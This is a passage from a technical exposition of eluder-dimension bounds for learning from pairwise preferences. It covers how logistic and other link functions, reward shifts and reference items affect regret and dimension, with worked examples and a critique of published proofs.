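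### Two bounds with the same exponential

The table compares the two kinds of bound for linear rewards in a dueling bandit with d = 10 features, a logistic link and B = 5, so κ is 150 and ρ is 38. It leaves out logarithms and numerical constants, and both columns start from a bound on squared errors in probability.

| | Measured on P | Measured on ΔR |
|---|---|---|
| Eluder dimension (upper bound) | dρ² ≈ 14,000 | d = 10 |
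| Squared radius of the confidence set | d = 10 | dκ² ≈ 226,000 |
| Regret | ρd√T ≈ 376√T, in probability | κd√T ≈ 1,504√T, in reward |

Each regret bound is the square root of the product of the dimension, the squared radius and T. The exponential comes from the dimension in the left column and from the radius in the right column. The remaining factor of 4 comes only from the units, since the slope of the link at a tie is ¼.

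Further from a tie, a unit of probability is worth more reward. But the logistic function is concave for positive differences, so regret in reward is at most B/(σ(B) − ½) times regret in probability. That factor is 10 at B = 5 and grows only linearly with B. (The conversion holds for single answers. When policies produce random trajectories, the chance of winning does not determine the average reward.)

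So a bound without κ can be just as exponential as one with it. Measuring error with the Kullback–Leibler divergence does change the rate. It reduces the squared radius on ΔR from dκ² to about dκ, apart from a factor linear in B. The regret is then of order d√(κT), which halves the exponent. In this example, that is 123√T before the factor linear in B.

Some papers define the eluder dimension on other classes. Wang and colleagues use the shifted reward class R̄. Ben Yahmed and colleagues use ΔR but weight each disagreement by the local slope of the link function. This keeps κ out of the leading term of their regret bound, which grows as √T, and leaves it only in the lower-order term, which grows at most logarithmically in T. *Thompson Sampling in Online RLHF with General Function Approximation* (2025) uses Bellman residuals, the differences between a predicted value and the reward plus the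 value predicted one step later.

| Work | Class measured | Where κ appears | Assumed reward range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen, Zhong and colleagues | P | inside the dimension, as ρ² for generalized linear preferences | none; bounded features and parameters in the linear cases |
| Yang and colleagues | ΔR | under the square root of the preference error | returns up to R_max; κ taken at 2R_max |
| Sekhari and colleagues | ΔR, or a similar class before the link | in the squared radius β, as κ and κ² | differences in [−1, 1], so κ ≤ 5.1 for the logistic link |
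| Wu and Sun | ΔR, with the ℓ1 dimension | as a factor in front of √T | each step in [0, 1]; κ about e^H |
| Wang and colleagues | R̄ | squared, in the number of comparisons | each trajectory in [0, H]; κ about e^H |
| Ben Yahmed and colleagues | ΔR, weighted by the local slope | only in the lower-order term | each answer in [−S, S]; κ up to about e^(2S) |

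## What is lost when only reward differences are observed?

Two reward functions give the same difference for every pair of answers exactly when one equals the other plus a constant. Taking differences therefore removes only the level of the rewards. This does not change which answer is best, nor does it change regret, which is a difference of rewards. The level matters when the learner must judge an answer on its own, for example to decide whether even the best answer is too poor to show. The learner can decide this from comparisons only if showing nothing is one of the options people compare.

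If people only compare answers to the same question, the rewards can be shifted by a different amount b(q) for each question q, not just by one constant, without changing any comparison. The rewards of answers to different questions therefore can't be compared, but the best answer to each question stays the same.

Observing only reward differences can change the eluder dimension, because the level of the rewards may carry information about which answer is best. To isolate this effect, suppose there is no link function and comparing x with x' returns r(x) − r(x') itself, perhaps with noise.

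### Linear and kernel rewards

For linear rewards, the difference ⟨θ, φ(x) − φ(x')⟩ is also linear, with the same unknown vector θ and the same number of features d. The only change is that the feature vector can be twice as long, and the bound on the dimension grows logarithmically with this length. In the earlier example with ten features and ε = 0.01, the limit on the number of surprises rises from about 350 to about 385. If a feature is the same for all answers, it cancels, and d falls by one.

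The linear case also shows why the eluder dimension grows little when the inputs are pairs of answers instead of single answers, although N answers form about N²/2 pairs. Any reward function on N answers is linear if each answer has its own feature, so for rewards between 0 and H the eluder dimension of ΔR is at most of order N log(HN/ε). For example, ten answers form 45 pairs, but nine differences observed without noise determine the other 36 if they connect all the answers.

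Kernel methods extend linear rewards to feature vectors with infinitely many coordinates. The learner works with the kernel k(x, y) = ⟨φ(x), φ(y)⟩, which measures how similar two answers are, and never computes the features themselves. The norm of a reward function is the length of the shortest θ that produces it. For differences, Pásztor, Kassraie and Krause (2024), in *Bandits with Preference Feedback*, use the dueling kernel

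k_D( (x₁, x₁'), (x₂, x₂') ) = k(x₁, x₂) + k(x₁', x₂') − k(x₁, x₂') − k(x₁', x₂).

This is the inner product of φ(x₁) − φ(x₁') and φ(x₂) − φ(x₂'), multiplied out. For a pair z = (x, x') and a reward function of norm S, the rewards of x and x' can differ by at most S√(k_D(z, z)). With the kernel e^(−|x−y|²/2), this limit is about 0.1·S for two answers at distance 0.1 and about 1.4·S for two answers far apart.

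Pásztor and colleagues prove that the difference function has the same norm under k_D as the reward function r has under k. Their proof assumes that the kernel's eigenfunctions, the basis functions into which it decomposes, average to zero, which fixes the constant that comparisons cannot reveal. They say this holds for translation-invariant kernels on symmetric domains, but it fails on a circle, where the constant function is an eigenfunction of such a kernel. The failure is harmless because the norm of the difference function is then the smallest norm among all the shifted copies r + c, so it cannot exceed the norm of r.

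Ben Yahmed and colleagues bound their variant of the eluder dimension for kernel classes by the information gain of the dueling kernel. Up to a factor of ½, this is the largest value that log det(I + K/λ) can take for T pairs, where K is the matrix of kernel values between them. The information gain serves the same purpose as the volume in Russo and Van Roy's proof for linear functions. Since each pair contains two answers, the information gain from T pairs is at most that from 2T single answers with λ halved. Observing only differences therefore raises this bound by little more than a constant factor. In *Bayesian Optimization from Human Feedback*, Kayal, Vakili and colleagues (2025) report that, for common kernels, the number of comparisons needed has the same order as the number of reward observations, even with the logistic link. *A Finite Time Analysis of Thompson Sampling for Bayesian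 Optimization* (2026) reports a similar match for Thompson sampling (also called posterior sampling).

### The shifted reward class

General classes need a different argument, because they have no feature vectors to subtract. Wang and colleagues simplify the problem by comparing every trajectory with one fixed reference trajectory τ₀. The learner then observes r(τ) − r(τ₀), which is the reward function lowered by a constant. As rewards lie between 0 and H, this function belongs to the shifted reward class

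R̄ = { r + c : r in R, −H ≤ c ≤ 0 }.

For linear rewards, the constant c acts as one more coordinate of θ, multiplied by a feature that always equals 1. The dimension of R̄ is then at most of order (d + 1) log(1/ε). For any class R and any ε below 1, Wang and colleagues state the bound

dim_E(R̄, ε) ≤ 216 · H · dim_E(R, ε/2)^1.5 / ε.

With H = 10, ε = 0.1 and a dimension of 10 for R, the right side is about 680,000.

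The proof starts from a sequence of m inputs that are all surprises for R̄. For each input xᵢ there is a function rᵢ in R and a constant cᵢ such that rᵢ + cᵢ nearly matches some target values yⱼ on the earlier inputs but misses yᵢ by at least ε. "Nearly" means that the root of the summed squared errors is at most ε. The argument then groups functions with similar constants:

1. Divide the interval [−H, 0] into bins of width w. There are about H/w bins, so at least one of them contains the constants of about mw/H surprises. Keep only these surprises and call their number k.
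2. Replace every constant in the bin by the bin's lower end c̄. This changes each value by at most w. The root of the summed squared errors rises to at most ε + √k·w, and the miss at the new input is still at least ε − w.
3. Choose w = ε/(4√k). The accumulated error is then at most 1.25ε and the miss at least 0.75ε. Because all k functions now have the same constant, it can be moved to the targets: rᵢ itself nearly matches yⱼ − c̄ on the earlier inputs and misses at xᵢ.
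4. These are nearly surprises for R. A counting lemma like the one behind the regret bound gives k ≤ 9 · dim_E(R, ε/2).
5. Every bin obeys this limit, so m is at most k times the number of bins. That is about k · 4H√k/ε, or 108 · H · dim_E(R, ε/2)^1.5/ε. Allowing for rounding gives the constant 216.

The exponent is 1.5 because the number of surprises in each bin is proportional to the dimension, and the number of bins is proportional to the square root of the dimension. More bins are needed when each can hold more surprises, because the rounding errors from step 2 add up over the inputs.

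The proof covers only part of the stated result because it keeps the targets yⱼ fixed throughout the sequence. This matches Li and colleagues' version of the eluder dimension, where one function in every witness is the true one. Wang and colleagues define the dimension with two functions that may both change from one input to the next, and the proof does not cover that case. Two such functions can differ by an almost constant amount, and removing the constant leaves no nearby pair in R to count. Fixed targets are enough for their purpose, which is to limit how often the learner must ask for a comparison.

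Step 4 also has a gap, but a small change fixes it. The counting lemma requires pairs of functions from R, and the shifted targets yⱼ − c̄ may not be the values of any function in R. The last of the k functions can replace these targets. By step 3, it lies within ε/4 of the targets on all but at most 24 of the earlier inputs. At the remaining inputs, it differs from rᵢ by at least ε/2, while the accumulated difference on the earlier inputs is at most 2.5ε. The lemma then applies, and the bound has the same form with a larger constant.

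### When the level reveals the best answer

The factor 1/ε looks like a by-product of the bins, but a simple class shows that it is necessary. Take answers x₀, x₁, …, xₙ and the n reward functions

fᵢ(x) = 2hi + h · 1[x = xᵢ], for i = 1, …, n.

Each function is flat at its own level 2hi, except for a bump of height h at xᵢ. The answer x₀ never has a bump. With n = 3, the rewards in units of h are:

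| Function | x₀ | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | After subtracting the reward of x₀ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0, 1, 0, 0 |
| f₂ | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 0, 0, 1, 0 |
| f₃ | 6 | 6 | 6 | 7 | 0, 0, 0, 1 |

Suppose first that the learner observes rewards directly. Two functions whose indices differ by D are 2hD apart, and a bump changes this by at most h. Their disagreement therefore lies between (2D − 1)h and (2D + 1)h at every answer. For this pair to be a witness at the m-th input of a sequence, the m − 1 earlier disagreements must satisfy

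(m − 1)(2D − 1)²h² ≤ ε'² < (2D + 1)²h².

So m − 1 is less than ((2D + 1)/(2D − 1))², which is at most 9, and the eluder dimension is at most 9 for every ε and n. A finer count lowers this bound to 3, because an answer cannot be a surprise twice and two functions can differ by as little as h at only one answer.

If the learner sees only comparisons with x₀, the levels cancel, and fᵢ(x) − fᵢ(x₀) is h at xᵢ and 0 everywhere else. These differences are the needle functions from the first example of an eluder dimension, with height h instead of 1, so the dimension is n − 1 for any ε below h.

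The highest reward is 2hn + h, so all rewards fit between 0 and H as long as n is at most H/(2h) − ½. With H = 1 and h = 0.01, up to 49 functions fit, and the dimension rises from 3 to 48. In general, for ε just below h, it rises from 3 to about H/(2ε). Any bound on the dimension of R̄ in terms of the dimension of R must therefore grow in proportion to H/ε, as the bound of Wang and colleagues does. The example does not test the exponent 1.5, because the dimension of R never exceeds 3.

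Here the larger dimension reflects a harder learning problem. A learner who measures one reward to within h can identify the level, and the level determines which answer has the bump. A learner who sees only comparisons has to search until a comparison includes that answer. Comparing two untested answers checks both at once, but this only halves the search.

With noise of standard deviation 1, the learner needs on the order of log(n)/h² reward observations to identify the level, but n/h² comparisons to find the bump. Each round spent away from the best answer adds h to the loss, so the total loss is on the order of log(n)/h with rewards and n/h with comparisons. If H = 1 and h shrinks as T^(−1/3), where T is the number of rounds, the loss is about T^(1/3) with rewards, up to a logarithm, and about T^(2/3) with comparisons. The standard lower bound for n unrelated options rules out a better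 rate for comparisons.

Such classes are contrived because the level of all the rewards has to encode the location of the best answer, much like the cheating code of Foster and Rakhlin. Normally, we can't infer which answer a rater likes best from the fact that they give everything high scores. A typical reward model, such as a neural network that adds a freely adjustable constant to its output, can also represent shifted copies of its reward functions. If R already contains every shift in R̄, the two classes are the same and the dimension cannot rise. Adding all shifted copies to the example removes the advantage of direct observation, since the level then gives no information about the bump and the dimension is at least n − 1 whether we observe rewards or only their differences.

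### Comparisons without a fixed reference

The bound for R̄ applies when every comparison includes the same item. The difference class ΔR also contains all other pairs, so its dimension is at least as large as with any fixed reference, and it can be much larger. If the example also includes an answer whose reward is 0 under every function, a comparison with this answer gives the reward of the other one, and the dimension with this reference is again small. But ΔR still includes the comparisons with x₀, so its dimension is still at least n − 1. A learner that knows of an answer with a fixed reward can avoid the search by always using it as the reference, but the dimension of ΔR does not reflect this option.

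The proof for R̄ does not obviously extend to ΔR. With a fixed reference, each reward function has a single offset, r(x₀), and the proof bins functions by that offset. If the second answer changes from round to round, the offset r(x') changes too, and functions in the same bin for one comparison can have very different offsets in the next.

Published analyses that use the eluder dimension of ΔR do not close this gap. Yang and colleagues assume that this dimension is finite. Ben Yahmed and colleagues bound their variant of it for linear and kernel rewards, but for general classes they leave it in the regret bound without relating it to the dimension of R.

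## How much can the link function change the eluder dimension?

If rewards are bounded, applying the link can raise or lower the eluder dimension by a factor of at most ρ² + 1, apart from a change of tolerance. Here ρ is the slope ratio L/c, where L is the largest slope of the link on [−B, B] and c = 1/κ is the smallest. Every reward class satisfies

dim_E(P, ε) ≤ (ρ² + 1) · dim_E(ΔR, ε/L).

The tolerance changes because disagreement is measured in probability for P and in reward for ΔR. The logistic link has L = ¼, so two reward differences must be more than 4ε apart before their probabilities can be more than ε apart. The right side therefore uses a tolerance of 4ε.

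### From probabilities to reward differences

Suppose two reward functions assign the differences a and b to the same pair of answers. By the mean value theorem,

c · |a − b| ≤ |σ(a) − σ(b)| ≤ L · |a − b|.

Now take m comparisons that are all surprises for P at some tolerance ε' ≥ ε. Each comes with a witness, a pair of reward functions whose predicted probabilities differ by more than ε' there, while their squared gaps on the earlier comparisons sum to at most ε'². The same two functions also predict reward differences:

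1. On the new comparison, these differ by more than α = ε'/L, because the slope is at most L.
2. On the earlier comparisons, the squared gaps sum to at most (ε'/c)², which equals ρ²α².

A witness for ΔR at tolerance α must have a sum of at most α², but this pair's sum can be ρ² times that limit.

The excess is largest when the earlier comparisons fall where the link is flattest and the new one falls where it is steepest. Under the logistic link with B = 5, a gap of 0.1 in reward difference changes the probability by about 0.025 near a tie, but only about 0.0007 near a difference of 5. Because the budget counts squared errors, about 1,414 comparisons near a difference of 5 use as much of it as one comparison near a tie.

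### Counting surprises with a larger budget

The counting lemma behind the regret bound for optimistic algorithms also turns the larger budget into a larger number of surprises. It goes back to Russo and Van Roy (2013), in *Eluder Dimension and the Sample Complexity of Optimistic Exploration*. Let F be any class of functions and let d = dim_E(F, α). Suppose each of m inputs comes with a pair of functions in F that differ by more than α at that input, and whose squared differences on the earlier inputs sum to at most β. Then

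m ≤ (β/α² + 1) · d.

The proof sorts the inputs into bins:

1. Let K be the largest whole number with Kd < m. If K = 0, then m ≤ d and there is nothing to prove. Otherwise, start with K empty bins.
2. Go through the inputs in order. Put each one into any bin where it is α-independent of the inputs already there.
3. The contents of a bin form a sequence in which every input is α-independent of its predecessors, so no bin can hold more than d inputs. Together the bins hold at most Kd, which is less than m. Some input x therefore fits into none of them, which means that x is α-dependent on the contents of every bin.
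4. The pair of functions for x differs by more than α at x. If its squared differences over some bin summed to at most α², x would be α-independent of that bin. So the sum exceeds α² in each of the K bins. The total is at most β, which gives K < β/α².
5. By the choice of K, m is at most (K + 1)d, which is less than (β/α² + 1)d.

With F = ΔR and β = ρ²α², the lemma gives m ≤ (ρ² + 1) · dim_E(ΔR, ε'/L). The dimension never decreases as the tolerance shrinks, so replacing ε' with ε proves the transfer bound.

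Since K is a whole number, the argument gives a slightly tighter bound: the factor is at most ρ² rounded up. For a linear link, ρ is 1, so the factor is 1 instead of 2. This is correct because a linear link only multiplies every gap by the same constant.

Ben Yahmed and colleagues prove a more general lemma that allows one measure of error on the earlier inputs and a different one on the new input. They use the expected log-loss for the earlier comparisons, and the squared gap in reward difference times the local slope for the new one. The argument with bins still works because it doesn't require comparing the two measures.

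### The reverse bound

The same argument also works in the other direction. Take a sequence of surprises for ΔR at tolerance ε' ≥ ε. On the new comparison, the two probabilities differ by more than cε'. On the earlier ones, their squared gaps sum to at most (Lε')², which is again ρ² times the square of the new threshold. The counting lemma gives

dim_E(ΔR, ε) ≤ (ρ² + 1) · dim_E(P, cε).

The tolerance cε can be very small. For example, matching a reward tolerance of 0.1 at B = 5 requires a probability tolerance of about 0.0007. At a coarser tolerance, saturation can make the preference class look simpler than it is.

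When rewards are bounded and the smallest slope is positive, the two bounds imply that ΔR has a finite dimension at every tolerance exactly when P does. In this setting, Yang and colleagues' assumption that ΔR has a finite dimension is therefore equivalent to assuming the same of P, up to constants that can be enormous.

For neural reward models, the link therefore cannot make an infinite dimension finite or a finite one infinite. A network with unlimited weights and its output clipped to lie between 0 and 1 can place an arbitrarily narrow spike of height 1 at any input, so the class contains infinitely many needles and both dimensions are infinite. Bounding the weights makes the dimension finite, but it can still be too large to be useful. Li and colleagues study a single rectified linear unit (ReLU), which outputs ⟨θ, x⟩ + b when this is positive and 0 otherwise. If θ and b together have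 length at most R, the eluder dimension for d-dimensional inputs is at least (R/4ε)^(d/2). With d = 20, R = 1 and ε = 0.01, that is about 95 trillion. The functions in their construction all give reward 0 to the input x = 0, so comparisons with that input reveal the reward itself, and ΔR has at least the same dimension. Reward differences in this class are at most √2, where the logistic factor ρ² + 1 is 3.5. The preference class therefore has a dimension of at least 27 trillion at a tolerance of 0.0016.

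### The size of the factor for the logistic link

For the logistic link, ρ = κ/4, so ρ² is about e^(2B)/16 when B is large. Each extra unit of reward difference then multiplies ρ² by about 7.4.

| B | Slope ratio ρ | Factor ρ² + 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| 2 | 2.4 | 6.7 |
| 5 | 38 | 1,400 |
| 10 | 5,500 | 3.0 × 10⁷ |

The dimension of P is at most the number of distinct pairs of answers, so it cannot grow this much when there are few answers. With ten answers, it is at most 45 for any link function and any B. The factor matters when the number of possible comparisons is large or infinite.

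### Generalized linear models and beyond

For linear rewards, one can also bound the dimension of P directly. Russo and Van Roy did this for generalized linear models and obtained a bound of order d · ρ² · log(1/ε). The proof follows their volume argument for linear functions, but the link's varying slope weakens one step. In the linear case, a surprise requires φᵀV⁻¹φ to exceed ½, where φ is the new feature vector and V collects the earlier ones. With a link, the threshold falls to 1/(2ρ²). Each surprise then multiplies the determinant of V by a factor that may be as small as 1 + 1/(2ρ²) instead of 3/2, so the same upper bound on the determinant allows about ρ² times as many surprises.

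Li and colleagues work out the constants. If the lengths of the parameter and feature vectors have product at most B, their bound is

4.75 · d · ρ² · log(24B²L²/ε²).

They also correct the original statement, which omits the length of the features from the logarithm. The omission matters because doubling every feature and halving every parameter leaves all the functions unchanged, so a valid bound can depend on the feature and parameter lengths only through their product.

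The transferred bound for P is almost the same as the direct bound. Li and colleagues' bound for linear functions at tolerance ε/L contains the same logarithm, and transferring it to P only replaces ρ² with ρ² + 1. With ten features, B = 5 and ε = 0.01, the linear bound is 609 surprises, the direct bound for P is about 861,000, and the transferred bound is about 862,000. Li and colleagues considered it open whether the factor ρ² is necessary. *Eluder dimension* has since proved a lower bound for a related dimension, and that bound also grows with the curvature.

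The transfer bound's advantage is that it doesn't need a linear structure. Adding features can sometimes create one. For example, Wang, Salakhutdinov and Yang (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with General Value Function Approximation*, cite a bound of order d² log(1/ε) for quadratic functions of d features, which are linear in the d² products of features. But this approach does not work for other classes.

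In an example from Li and colleagues, each answer has d features equal to 1 or −1, and its reward is the parity, or product, of the features in some unknown subset. The eluder dimension of these rewards is at most d. But writing them all as an increasing function of a linear one takes at least 2^(d/2) − 1 features, about a million for d = 40, so the generalized linear bound is useless. To apply the transfer bound, we can compare every answer with the one whose features all equal 1. That answer has reward 1 for every subset, so taking differences leaves the dimension at 40 or less. Reward differences are at most 2, so the transfer bound limits the preference dimension on these comparisons to about 267.

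### Comparing links

The transfer bound applies to any increasing link whose smallest slope on [−B, B] is positive. The table gives the slope ratio for four links, first with the difference bound fixed, then with the probability of an upset fixed for the most lopsided pair. The Cauchy and probit links are the cumulative distribution functions of the Cauchy and normal distributions.

| Link | σ(z) | ρ in terms of B | B = 5 | B = 10 | 1% upsets | 0.1% upsets |
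|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | ½ + z/(2B) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cauchy | ½ + arctan(z)/π | 1 + B² | 26 | 101 | 1,014 | 101,000 |
| Logistic | 1/(1 + e^(−z)) | (e^B + 2 + e^(−B))/4 | 38 | 5,500 | 25 | 250 |
| Probit | normal distribution function | e^(B²/2) | 2.7 × 10⁵ | 5 × 10²¹ | 15 | 118 |

The same difference in reward gives a different probability of winning under each link. At a difference of 5, the worse answer wins once in 16 comparisons under the Cauchy link, once in 149 under the logistic link and once in 3.5 million under the probit link. So although the probit link looks by far the worst at a fixed B and the Cauchy link looks mild, the columns for B compare people who differ greatly in how decisive they are.

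If we instead fix the upset rate, which is how often the worse answer wins, the order of the three curved links reverses. At a 1% upset rate, ρ² + 1 is about 225 for the probit link, 640 for the logistic link and a million for the Cauchy link. The Cauchy distribution has heavy tails, so its link approaches 1 very slowly. Reducing the upset rate from 1% to 0.1% requires increasing the reward difference from 32 to 318, and the link is almost flat over that range. Since rescaling the rewards does not change ρ, the columns with fixed upset rates are the fairer comparison.

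The linear link avoids the factor, but only if no reward difference exceeds B. One can clip the link to 0 and 1 outside that range, but then it is flat there.

### Flat links

If the link is flat anywhere on [−B, B], the smallest slope is 0 and both bounds are vacuous. The dimension can then increase or decrease without limit.

The ReLU example from Li and colleagues shows how the eluder dimension can increase. The functions ⟨θ, x⟩ + b are linear in d + 1 features. With 20 inputs and ε = 0.01, their eluder dimension is at most about 1,300 before the ReLU is applied and 95 trillion afterwards. The construction uses a huge number of directions that are not too close to each other and, for each one, a function that is positive only near that direction. The ReLU turns the negative values into 0, so each function is nonzero only near its own direction. The ReLU itself is not a preference link,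 but the clipped linear link has the same shape at its lower corner, so the construction also works for comparisons with a fixed reference answer.

In the other direction, a flat link can erase differences between reward functions. Wang, Liu and Jin illustrate this with a link for which the option with the higher reward always wins. A run ends in one of three outcomes. A safe action always leads to the middle outcome, and a gamble leads to the best or the worst with equal probability. If the best, middle and worst outcomes have rewards 0.5, 0 and −1, the gamble earns −0.25 on average and the safe action is better. If the rewards are 1, 0 and −0.5, the gamble earns 0.25 on average and is better. Both reward functions rank the outcomes in the same order, so they predict the same comparisons. A class containing just these two has dimension 1 in reward differences for any ε below 0.5, but dimension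 0 in preferences.

A small preference dimension is no advantage if it comes from a flat link, because the learner may never find out which policy is best. The problem arises because actions have random outcomes, so the learner needs to know how much better one outcome is than another. If each action had one definite reward, the order of the actions would be enough to identify the best one.

### Unknown links

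The analyses so far assume that the learner knows the link. Wang, Liu and Jin show that a learner that has to choose between just two candidate links may be unable to find the best policy, even if it knows every comparison probability exactly. Their candidates are the logistic link and a bent line with slope 1 for differences from 0 to 0.3 and slope 0.516 for larger ones. Again there are three outcomes. A safe action always leads to the middle one, and the alternative is a gamble between the other two.

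| | Logistic link | Bent link |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards of the best, middle and worst outcome | 0.847, 0, −1.386 | 0.2, 0, −0.3 |
| Best beats middle | 70% | 70% |
| Middle beats worst | 80% | 80% |
| Best beats worst | 90.3% | 90.3% |
| Average reward of a gamble with a 61% chance of the best outcome | −0.024 | 0.005 |
| Better action | safe | gamble |

(The paper gives the gamble a 39% chance of the best outcome. With that number the safe action is better under both links, so the two probabilities need swapping.)

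Neither link is close to flat on the differences that occur here. The factor ρ² + 1 is about 9 for the logistic link and 5 for the bent one. The eluder dimension therefore does not reflect the difficulty that two combinations of rewards and link fit the same data.

Zhang and Ying (2026), in *Sign-SZPO*, nevertheless give a guarantee for an unknown link. Their method changes both the feedback and the goal. A person compares two batches of D runs each, and the preference probability depends on the difference between the average returns of the batches. The link must be increasing and smooth, with σ(−z) = 1 − σ(z) and a positive slope at 0. The method improves a policy directly, without estimating rewards:

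1. Change the policy's parameters by a small step in a random direction.
2. Run the old and the new policy to produce N pairs of batches, and ask for a preference on each pair.
3. Take a majority vote. If the new policy wins, move the parameters in that direction, and otherwise move them in the opposite direction.

The vote only has to reveal which policy is better, not by how much, so the learner never needs to invert the link.

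Batches can also resolve the ambiguity in Wang, Liu and Jin's example. If the person compares single runs, the gamble beats the safe action 50.5% of the time under either link, so a majority vote favours the gamble even when it is the worse action. With batches of two runs, some batches contain one best and one worst outcome, and the probability that such a batch wins depends on the link. The gamble then wins 49.7% of comparisons under the logistic link and 50.5% under the bent link, so the majority picks the right action in both cases. But a margin of 0.3 percentage points takes tens of thousands of votes to detect.

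In general, Zhang and Ying show that batch comparisons reliably identify the better policy once the two differ in value by about H/√D, for returns between 0 and H. Let ε_D be this threshold. After T updates of a policy with p parameters, the expected length of the gradient is at most of order

√p · ( √(H/T) + 1/(√σ'(0) · N^(1/4)) + √ε_D ),

up to logarithms. The link enters through its slope at a tie instead of its smallest slope, because the method compares policies that are nearly equal. The guarantee is weaker than a regret bound, however. A short gradient means only that small changes to the policy would barely improve it, and a much better policy may exist elsewhere. Progress is also slow in the number of comparisons, since halving the middle term takes 16 times as many. And the last term shrinks only if people can judge the average of a large batch, which Zhang and Ying themselves doubt.

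They tested the method on two simulated robots, with artificial preferences generated from either a logistic or a clipped linear link. They used single runs and one comparison per update, whereas the theory uses large batches. The closest competing method, ZPG, estimates the size of each improvement by inverting an assumed logistic link.

| Final return | Logistic preferences | Linear preferences |
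|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, ZPG | 1,734 | 1,346 |
| HalfCheetah, Sign-SZPO | 1,589 | 1,542 |
| Hopper, ZPG | 3,079 | 2,831 |
| Hopper, Sign-SZPO | 3,055 | 3,006 |

ZPG did slightly better than Sign-SZPO when its assumption about the link was correct. When the assumption was wrong, ZPG lost 8% to 22% of its return, while Sign-SZPO lost 2% to 3%. Some of ZPG's loss may have come from the change of link itself, which alters how informative each comparison is, but Sign-SZPO faced the same change and lost little. ZPG still learned useful behaviour with the wrong link, which Zhang and Ying attribute to it getting the direction of each improvement right and misjudging only the size.

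## Is the exponential dependence real or a product of the proof?

The factor ρ² in the transfer bound is only an upper limit on the link function's effect, and a better proof might have lowered it. Bakhtiari, Ayoub and colleagues prove in *Eluder dimension* that the dimension does grow exponentially for some classes, but this doesn't settle whether learning also becomes exponentially harder.

### Actions in the flat tail

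The theorem concerns functions σ(⟨θ, a⟩), where an action a is a vector of d features with length at most 1, and θ has length at most S. For the logistic link and S ≥ 4, some sets of actions and parameters have an eluder dimension of at least

(d − 1)/(4b) · e^(b/4300), with b = min(⌊S⌋, d − 1),

at every tolerance up to 1/8.

The construction uses the fact that high-dimensional space has room for many nearly orthogonal directions. Only b directions in b dimensions can be exactly orthogonal. If we allow a small overlap (the inner product of two unit vectors), their number can grow exponentially with b. For a single block of features, the construction works as follows:

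1. Choose unit vectors u₁, …, u_N whose pairwise overlaps are at most ζ in size.
2. Let action aⱼ be (1, uⱼ)/√2, so all actions share one feature and each has its own direction.
3. Let the true parameter be θ⋆ = (−S, 0)/√2. Every action then has reward −S/2, which lies in the flat tail of the link.
4. For each j, add an alternative θⱼ = (−S, S·uⱼ)/√2. It raises the reward of aⱼ to 0, where the link is steepest. Any other action aₖ gets −(S/2)(1 − ⟨uⱼ, uₖ⟩), which is still in the tail.

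The witness for aⱼ is the pair θ⋆ and θⱼ, which disagree strongly about aⱼ and very little about the earlier actions. The table shows the disagreement when every overlap is ½. Its last three rows show how many earlier actions fit in the error budget. This budget is the squared disagreement on the new action or, for log-loss, the excess loss on that action.

| | S = 10 | S = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| True probability of every action | 0.0067 | 0.000045 |
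| Alternative's probability for an earlier action | 0.076 | 0.0067 |
| Alternative's probability for the new action | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Earlier actions that fit, measured in probability | 51 | 5,700 |
| Earlier actions that fit, measured in excess log-loss | 12 | 108 |
| Earlier actions that fit, measured in reward | 4 | 4 |

The reward of an earlier action changes by S/4 and that of the new action by S/2, so the ratio of the squared changes is 4 for any S. The link function makes the earlier action's change in probability exponentially small in S, while the new action's probability still changes by nearly ½. The limit on the sum of squared probability changes over earlier actions therefore allows roughly e^(S/2)/4 of them.

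When there are more features than one block needs, the theorem repeats the construction in separate blocks of b features. An alternative from one block leaves all actions in the other blocks at −S/2, so those actions use none of the alternative's budget. Repeating the construction gives the factor (d − 1)/b.

The theorem measures each surprise by its expected excess log-loss, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true and predicted probabilities, and adds these losses without squaring them. The result also holds under the original definition, because the excess loss is always at least twice the squared gap in probability. In the theorem's sequence, the excess losses on earlier actions sum to at most 1/8, so the squared gaps sum to at most 1/16. The gap at the new action is at least 0.38, so the same sequence is an ordinary eluder sequence for any tolerance up to 0.38.

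### Adding a reference item

The theorem is about single actions, but it extends to preferences if we add an item x₀ whose features are all zero. The reward of x₀ is 0 under every parameter, so the probability of preferring aⱼ to x₀ is σ(⟨θ, aⱼ⟩), the function in the theorem. The preference class P contains all these comparisons, so its eluder dimension is also exponential in min(S, d). The reward class is still linear, with an eluder dimension of order d log(1/ε).

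The gap can be large even with a moderate number of features. In 24 dimensions, the shortest vectors of the Leech lattice, a dense arrangement of points, give 196,560 directions with pairwise overlaps of at most ½. Negative overlaps are harmless because they push an action further into the tail. With 25 features and S = 20, the preference class therefore has an eluder dimension above 5,600 at a tolerance just below ½. At the matching reward tolerance of 2, the volume argument limits the same comparisons to about 560 surprises in reward.

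### What the constant 1/4300 means

As stated, the factor e^(b/4300) reaches 2 only once S is about 3,000 and there are at least that many features. Realistic reward ranges are far smaller. The theorem proves that the dimension grows exponentially, but it gives no useful estimate of the dimension for ranges such as S = 10.

The constant is tiny because one formula must hold for every S ≥ 4, and S = 4 is the worst case. The full theorem has a more complicated exponent, which approaches S/40 for large S, so the factor doubles near S = 35. Even this version exceeds d − 1 only from about S = 290, because it is divided by 4b.

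Part of the remaining weakness comes from the lemma that supplies the directions. It guarantees ⌊e^(b/32)⌋ directions with overlaps of at most ½. For b = 24 it guarantees two, while the Leech lattice gives 196,560.

With enough features, the construction gives a growth rate close to that of the upper bound. If S = 20 and overlaps are at most 0.1, all rewards lie between −11 and 0, so B = 11 and ρ² is about 220 million. The error budget then allows 41 million earlier actions, and by the lemma, about 14,000 features are enough to provide that many directions. The reward differences in these comparisons allow at most about 315,000 surprises. In general, smaller overlaps bring the rate as close to e^(2B) as we like, while the number of features needed grows only in proportion to B. Therefore no bound of order d·e^(cB) with c below 2 can hold for all d, even with extra logarithmic factors, which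 largely answers the question that Li and colleagues left open.

With a fixed number of features d, by contrast, the growth is not exponential. If two actions are closer than about ε/(2S), no pair of parameters can disagree strongly about one and hardly at all about the other, so at most two actions from any small region of the feature space can count toward the dimension. Counting the regions bounds the dimension by a constant times (7S/ε)^d, which is only a power of S. Ben Yahmed and colleagues cite the theorem as showing that the global eluder dimension necessarily scales with κ, but that is accurate only if the number of features grows with the reward range.

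### A large dimension in an easy problem

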